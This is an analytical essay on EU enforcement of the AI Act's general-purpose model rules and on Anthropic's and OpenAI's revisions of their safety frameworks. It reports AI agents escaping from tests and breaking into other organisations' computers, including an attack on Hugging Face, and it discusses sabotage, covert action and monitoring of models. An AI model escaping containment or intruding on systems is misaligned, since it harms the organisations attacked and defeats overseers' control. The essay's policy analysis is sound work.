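The European Commission appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs in September 2024 and divided them among four working groups. Its *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence, and a balance of countries and genders.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
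| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Most of them were researchers. Schaake was a former member of the European Parliament, and Bommasani also helped write the California expert report.

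Nearly 430 organisations and individuals sent comments before the first draft. About a thousand took part overall, including AI companies, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. They could answer surveys and attend working group meetings. The companies that build models also had separate workshops with the drafters, which the chairs disclosed in their note to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

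The code went through three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

The drafters first planned to attach performance indicators to the measures. For instance, a company whose model had a certain dangerous capability would have had to apply certain safeguards and meet indicators showing that they were in place. The drafters included no indicators in the third draft and told participants not to expect any in the final code. They strengthened the reporting duties instead. Reports can cover things that an indicator would miss, but they leave the regulator to decide case by case whether a company has done enough.

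### How the rule on outside evaluators changed

The first draft included a measure called "Independent expert systemic risk and mitigation assessments". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, praised the third draft for making it harder for companies to opt out of outside assessment, which the second draft had evidently made too easy. But the institute thought the third draft's safeguards were much weaker than the first's, with a narrower range of risks and less protection for whistleblowers.

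Some industry groups called the third draft's outside risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A think tank called interface asked the drafters to make outside assessment the default, and to excuse a company only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It argued that a firm rule would encourage new organisations to enter a field that had few.

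Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, reports that there was even discussion of removing the requirement before the final version. It survived, in Appendix 3.5 of the chapter on safety and security. Independent evaluators must test a model with systemic risk unless one of two exemptions applies:

- The company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, partly by comparing their results on standard tests.
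- The company has been unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

The second exemption is close to what interface had proposed. The first, an addition, makes sense for a minor update but could cause trouble if two models score alike on standard tests and behave differently elsewhere. Still, the evaluators and campaign groups got more of what they wanted on this measure than the industry did. The rule also goes further than SB 53, though it covers only tests of the model and doesn't require an audit of the company.

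### What signatories must do

The safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risks. Such a company has to write a safety framework and decide, before releasing a model, what level of risk it will accept. It then works through roughly these steps for each model:

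1. Identify the risks, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
2. Work out how each kind of harm could come about, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare the result with the level of risk it has said it will accept, and add safeguards if the risk is too high.
4. Report the assessment to the AI Office.
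5. Monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and reassess the risks when one occurs.

The second step deals with probabilities, which xAI and OpenAI had left out of the thresholds in their voluntary frameworks. The code still lets each company choose its own limit, but the company has to explain the choice to a regulator, which can demand more information and order changes if it isn't satisfied.

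### Who signed

The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, the two companies behind the 2023 campaign for self-regulation, also signed. Many of the other signatories are too small for the safety chapter to affect them. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

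Companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more certainty that they are complying with the Act, but Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. He had a point about outside evaluators, since the Act leaves open who does the testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has since described outside testing as a duty under the Act, which suggests that the Commission may expect it from Meta too.

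xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

### Whether the industry had too much influence

The separate workshops gave model companies access to the drafters that campaign groups and academics did not have. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, complained that the third draft moved away from the spirit of the Act. It objected especially to how little companies would have to disclose. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the draft relied largely on what the companies were already doing. *Lawyers for EU Commission, Parliament clash on AI Act interpretations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes a different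 dispute, between the European Parliament's lawyers and the Commission's. Parliamentary officials argued that the code paid too little attention to threats to fundamental rights and democracy.

The Commission usually answered that independent experts had written the code, with comments from more than a thousand participants. The chairs also described themselves as independent and said they were trying to make the process as open as they could. This is a fair reply to the claim that the companies wrote the text, but a weaker one to the complaint about access, because an independent author who hears one side more often may still be swayed by it.

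The workshops alone don't prove capture. The narrower range of risks and the weaker protection for whistleblowers are more suspicious, since it's hard to think of a technical reason to protect fewer whistleblowers. But the drafters kept outside evaluation, which was among the measures the industry disliked most, so the companies probably softened the code without controlling it.

### The digital omnibus

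In November 2025, four months after the code appeared, the Commission proposed to simplify the Act itself as part of a package called the digital omnibus. The Council and Parliament reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Mondaq's *The Council And Parliament Agree To Slim Down And Delay Parts* explains that the main change was to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring. These rules were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into other products.

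Critics think the delay could have permanent effects. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system already on sale before the new date might never have to comply unless its maker changed it substantially. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl blamed the delay on industry pressure. They found that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. A researcher at the Observatory said that only one of the 11 or 12 participants in one consultation on AI policy came from civil society.

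The omnibus did not delay enforcement against the providers of general-purpose models. It also clarified that the AI Office supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a frontier company's chatbot. So the companies with the most dangerous models gained less from the omnibus than the makers of ordinary high-risk software did.

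### Powers and penalties since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to test them, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue, far above SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

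Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations of a model, including its source code. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must provide access and how the Commission appoints the experts. It also gives a company the right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings before any fine. These protections are ordinary, but they take time, and the company may have replaced the model before the case ends.

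The Commission appears to have the power to take a model off the market. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Future of Life Institute's overview of the code also lists recalls among the Commission's powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, disagrees. He told MLex (2026) that the Commission cannot remove a model and that fines are its strongest weapon. He also argues, more convincingly, that a ban on the European market may not achieve much if people can still reach the model over the internet.

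The Act's penalty is large enough to matter in the two-company game, so the Act's effect now depends mostly on the chance of detection. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models. Outside scientists also assist the office.

### The scientific panel

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office on the risks of general-purpose models and how to test them. The members, most of them academics, serve for two years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

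Besides giving advice, the panel can send the Commission an alert about a model if a simple majority of members votes to do so. The Commission can respond by demanding information, evaluating the model, requiring changes, or classifying the model as a systemic risk, which brings the stricter duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a request for information needs the support of only a third of the members, or 20 people.

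Member states had a say in who got a seat on the scientific panel. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, objected in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that they had pressed the Commission into national quotas, with at least one expert from each country and 80 percent from the EU and four neighbouring states. Zenner doubted that every small country had someone with deep knowledge of frontier models. All 27 member states got a seat, and ten of the 60 experts come from outside the EU and those neighbours.

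The panel still includes people who have tested frontier models, as Zenner wanted. Marius Hobbhahn runs the evaluator Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage led the proposal for frontier AI audits. Both could have an interest in rules that create more work for evaluators. Four of the code's 13 drafters (Anderljung, Bengio, Castets-Renard and Samwald) are also members, so they may advise on how well their own text works. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, which at least lets outsiders look for conflicts.

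### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The new powers took effect within days of the first disclosures that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an earlier incident, in May.

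The Commission's first formal step was to send questions to more than 30 AI companies. Virkkunen told TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, because the models had become so hard to assess.

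On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. On 6 November it asked both companies more specifically how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had been filing reports, but that these did not give a full picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

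As under SB 53, a company cannot report an escape that it hasn't noticed. Large fines may encourage better monitoring, but they could also discourage a company from looking closely for escapes, unless the regulator punishes poor monitoring as well as late reports.

The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

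Politics may affect the timing. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and threatened retaliation after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Before enforcement began, a group of researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission not to hold back. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

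### Does the Act cover models that are still in testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. The escapes happened during tests, and some of the models had not been released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the AI Act is a product law, built around the moment when something goes on sale. If a model had not gone on sale, the duties to assess and reduce its risks may not have begun.

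The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Agents that attack real companies are acting in the real world, but legislators probably had planned trials in mind, and a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed system doesn't fit that description well.

Pistillo (2025) offers another answer in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, arguing that a company puts an AI system into service when its own staff start using it in the EU, even if no customer has used it yet, and that the exemption covers only what happens before then. This could matter in OpenAI's case because, by the company's own account, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Pistillo's argument would still need a link to the EU, such as European staff who used the system or its output.

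OpenAI might then cite Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. He borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions as science and scaling up a production process as product development. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that helps build the company's next product. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because some pure science is enormous (the Large Hadron Collider, for example) and research often has unplanned commercial uses.

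The Commission has not settled on one answer:

- It told Soares that the duties apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement.
- It told MLex that internal use, including the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.
- One of its officials said, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

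The official's version would do the least to prevent escapes, because a company's duties would start only with the escape, when it is too late to assess the risk. This version would also require the Commission to show an effect on the EU market, which may be why the Commission asked which incidents had happened in Europe. The first version would cover the preparation of a test as well as its consequences, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 2(8), at least for a model that the company never releases.

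Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately did not give enough legal certainty. He thinks legislators will have to change the Act if the exemption is as broad as some lawyers believe. Uuk replied that the law cannot have been meant to create a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave the laboratory. If the Commission fines either company, it will have to commit to one reading of the law, and the company can ask the EU's courts to reject that reading.

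## Companies rewrite their own safety limits, 2025–2026

California and the EU can now fine frontier companies, but neither sets a level of danger at which a company must stop building a model. Most promises to stop have been in the companies' own voluntary frameworks, which they can rewrite. OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote theirs as their models approached the limits the companies had set.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

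OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the document at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, on 15 April 2025. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" could make an existing kind of disaster much more likely, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could make a new kind of disaster possible, so it needs adequate safeguards during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

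The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another company builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to:

- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- stay more protective than the other company, and share information to support that claim.

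The reasoning is that OpenAI's caution achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether a model could spread disinformation.

The conditions limit the clause somewhat, and a public acknowledgement would at least alert outsiders. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the first is easy to meet if each company considers only the risk it adds. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 5 percent chance of a disaster, and five other companies would each add 1 percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each could call its own addition small, but together they would raise the risk to 10 percent.

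Under another passage, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A rival's carelessness can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or having to make an announcement.

Under the framework's strictest rule, if a model became Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. But OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, so it could change the rule before it applied.

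### Anthropic's limits before its first level 3 model

Anthropic started loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety margin between a warning and a real danger. It said that three months was too short for careful testing and that nobody could yet predict such margins reliably. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully followed the old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some of the tests to establish the margin. Both of its reasons for the changes are plausible, but the changes also eased rules that the company had failed to meet.

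In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who write for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, point out that the October version also widened an exception based on competitors' actions. The 2023 policy had allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency. The October version allowed them whenever another company had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

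In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define level 4 before it built a level 3 model. On 14 May, it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which specifies the attackers it must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help novices make biological weapons, though it had not established that it could.

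Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of breaking its promise about level 4. The company replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had a defined process for changes, which required board approval. It later added that it had set capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete responded that the original promise also covered tests to warn when a model was approaching those thresholds.

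Anthropic followed its own procedure when it dropped the promise, and it recorded the change in a document linked from the main version history. Its reason was that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in neat levels. But the promise was meant to make the company plan for the next level of danger before it built a model at the current one. Anthropic dropped it about two months before releasing such a model, so the promise never constrained a release.

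The change on insiders has a better technical argument. Anthropic thought the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. That was more likely to result from someone getting around the model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights. Still, Anthropic had promised the White House in 2023 to guard against insider threats, and it was only days from having to meet the standard when it settled which insiders the standard covered.

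The policy had some effect when its requirements first became binding. Anthropic credits it with the development of classifiers, software that screens requests and answers for help with weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, but a specific, achievable requirement probably helped.

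### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Version 3.0 removed that commitment. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to doing the latter alone.

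| Danger | What Anthropic will do regardless | What it recommends for every frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its level 3 ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to threats | Make the same argument about well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security for model weights |
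| Sabotage by a model with wide access to sensitive systems | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, how it monitors them and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or greatly speeding up research in AI or another sensitive field | Pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly | Make a strong argument that users, thieves, employees and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

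Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and mainly weakened its promises about future models. The old policy would have required security against state-backed thieves at a later level, while the new policy only recommends it. Anthropic promises to describe the risk of sabotage and expects, but does not promise, to meet the stricter recommendation as well.

The new version also raised a limit that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but said that ruling it out was getting harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, the ability to fit two years of AI progress at the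 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic no longer had to decide whether its next model could replace an entry-level researcher, though it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also removed references to cyberattacks and to nuclear and radiological weapons. The old policy had listed cyberattacks as a danger under active assessment, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the change. They suggest Anthropic may have thought these dangers unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Although neither case was a catastrophe, both make the omission harder to defend.

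### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 says when Anthropic will take its rivals into account. It makes three commitments:

- **If Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of a catastrophe is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
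- **If its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a similar argument, it will match or exceed their precautions. It will delay until it can.
- **If a competitor finds a better safeguard.** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if the cost would be similar, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

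The table compares the promises to delay with those in the previous version.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
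| A close rival lacks equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, while urging the government to act | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most because companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models, and a lack of clear evidence about competitors is enough to leave Anthropic free to continue developing a dangerous model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing such a model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, but the text does not require a competitor to have released anything.

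The phrase "highly capable" leaves another gap because it covers only models past the threshold for automating or greatly speeding up research. A model could be very useful for making a new biological weapon without reaching that threshold. The appendix would then not commit Anthropic to delay, even if the company were a year ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's promise to keep protections at least as strong as level 3 would still apply, but Williams and Freund note that the policy is unclear about whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep that promise.

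In the repeated two-company game, a pact can last because each company goes slowly until the other races. Anthropic's old policy worked in roughly the same way. It started with strict safeguards and could loosen them if a rival was careless, so two companies with that policy would both have started carefully. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must see strong evidence that its rivals are careful before it has to match them. If every company adopted this rule, each could wait for the others, and nobody would have to slow down except a clear leader, which would have to delay only until the others caught up.

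### A roadmap, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic added three things to make up for the weaker promises. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress, but the company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it.

By April 2026, Anthropic had met two goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. These are weak evidence of progress, because a company can launch a project without becoming more secure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describe a more demanding goal, which was to have an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined.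 On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with reward schemes it had run between April and September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but it had committed to a measurable test in advance.

The second addition is a risk report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks, including any that does large-scale research without human help. This addresses much of METR's complaint about tests done only before release. Anthropic must estimate the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, it must also compare itself with them and say what it has done to encourage regulation. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit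 Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument on misaligned models into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and lists reasons the argument could be wrong.

Anthropic also promised outside review of some risk reports. The reviewer would receive a version with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic would not restrict what the reviewer published, including criticism of its conduct, except to protect confidential information. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied in 2025 gave outsiders this freedom. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff, and they should not depend on companies like it for their survival.

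But the review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A report that left out nothing important would not need review, even if it said that an extremely dangerous model was ready for release. Anthropic called the practice an experiment and said no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could have encouraged such organisations by promising to work with them.

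### Changes from April to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. On 2 April, it added a non-binding statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix did not require it. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause.

The revision of 29 April strengthened outside checks by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review at any time and to approve the reviewer. The change partly fixes the narrow rule in version 3.0, although the Trust can ask for the review to stay private.

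On 26 May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model now has to be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could do the most difficult work, which seems harder than the earlier requirement of giving significant help to an expert team. But the weapon's consequences now only have to be comparable to those of COVID-19, rather than far worse.

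Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from 8 July, requires the company to disclose each time it removes something from a public risk report. Version 3.0 had promised the complete text to all staff with regular security clearance, but now at least 200 people must get it and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. However, version 3.0 had relied on employees to notice if the public version was misleading, and fewer of them can now check it against the complete text.

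The July version also redefined the research threshold. A company's models cross it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research and seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which companies use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so at double speed that gain would take one year.

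Anthropic measures acceleration against how fast AI advanced before automation contributed much. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. Progress would then be twice as fast as without them, since two years of threefold gains make ninefold. This would not cross the threshold, however, because overall progress would not have sped up. Anthropic argues that progress in this case might continue at the same pace, and that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. That distinction is reasonable, but the same threshold also determines when the promises to delay and the compulsory outside review begin, so a technical change to it can postpone both.

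### The argument for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In the two-company game, a company that paces against a racing rival gets the worst result. The argument depends on Anthropic doing more good at the frontier than harm by adding to the competition, which the company has an obvious interest in believing. Anthropic also said that the situation had not yet arisen, so version 3.0 prepared for a future conflict between safety and competition.

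A second argument is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic says that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but the tests do not show that they are dangerous either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished. Anthropic could add classifiers as a precaution despite this doubt. Stopping development on equally uncertain evidence would be a far greater sacrifice, and it would be hard to persuade rivals or governments to join in.

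This gave Anthropic's staff a reason to decide that a model had not reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. Williams and Freund accept much of the reasoning. They say Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception for competitors, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk. Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, but came to prefer dropping the promise openly because they doubted that Anthropic would really have paused.

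### The argument against

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on when making important decisions. He gives the company credit for admitting the change in advance but says that breaking the promise will make future agreements between companies and with governments harder to reach. A company that has dropped one promise under competitive pressure will find it harder to convince a rival that it will keep the next.

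Anthropic's old policy always allowed amendments and had an exception for careless competitors, as its defenders can point out, but the exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct people who understood it that way. The company could benefit from the trust this impression created among staff, customers and officials, so it bears some responsibility for their disappointment.

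The other objection is that a limit is useless if a company can drop it because of competition, since competition is the main reason a company would want to cross it. In version 3.0, Anthropic does promise to publish risk reports, maintain its existing safeguards and delay in two situations, so Mowshowitz goes too far when he says, in a second post on thezvi, that version 3.0 is a plan and nothing in it is a commitment. But the two situations are when Anthropic has a clear lead and when its rivals are careful, which is when a delay would hurt it least. The policy requires no delay in a close race against a careless company, when a promise to pause would be most valuable and would hurt Anthropic most.

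The change therefore went further than Anthropic's main argument justifies. The risk of losing to a careless rival is a good reason for an exception, but the old policy already had that exception. The risk does not explain why Anthropic should be free to continue when it does not know what its rivals are doing, or why a clear leader should promise to delay a model that speeds up research but not one that helps make weapons.

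The ambiguity of the tests is a better reason to change who interprets them than to remove the consequences. In Gujarat, the researchers reduced false pollution reports by changing how auditors were assigned and paid, while leaving the pollution limits in place. Anthropic could similarly have let outside evaluators decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Few organisations could have taken on this role in 2026, but the company could have set a deadline for handing over the decision. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would have been easy to keep, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the roadmap's goals.

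The argument from candour is stronger, because a promise that a company privately expects to break misleads regulators into thinking they have less to do. Version 3.0 says openly that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge whether companies' safety arguments are adequate. This is a change of emphasis from 2024, when Anthropic asked Senator Wiener to remove a proposed AI agency from SB 1047. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's lobbying in early 2026 still fell short of what its own argument required. By November, its chief executive, Amodei, was calling for laws to pace development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

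Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like the risk reports. OpenAI's next changes mostly did the opposite.

### OpenAI pauses some training

In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It had also stopped many research projects related to Astra or to cyberattacks until they could meet a tougher security standard.

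OpenAI also began rewriting the framework. It applied stricter safeguards to later stages of training, started its safety work earlier and expanded its monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computation needed for the new monitoring at about 20 percent. A company in a close race would normally prefer to use that computation for better models, so the figure suggests that OpenAI was making a real sacrifice. OpenAI said the changes were not only a response to the Hugging Face attack, but the attack had greatly increased the pressure on it to act.

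On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to get this rating. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before a model reached this level, but it appears to have still been using the 2025 version. So the rule did have an effect, but OpenAI wrote the new safeguards and decided for itself when they were good enough to continue.

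Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, each argument would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing a framework for it. If OpenAI adopts the idea, its staff will have to argue that a run is safe to continue, whereas Anthropic's old policy required a pause only after a test had shown warning signs.

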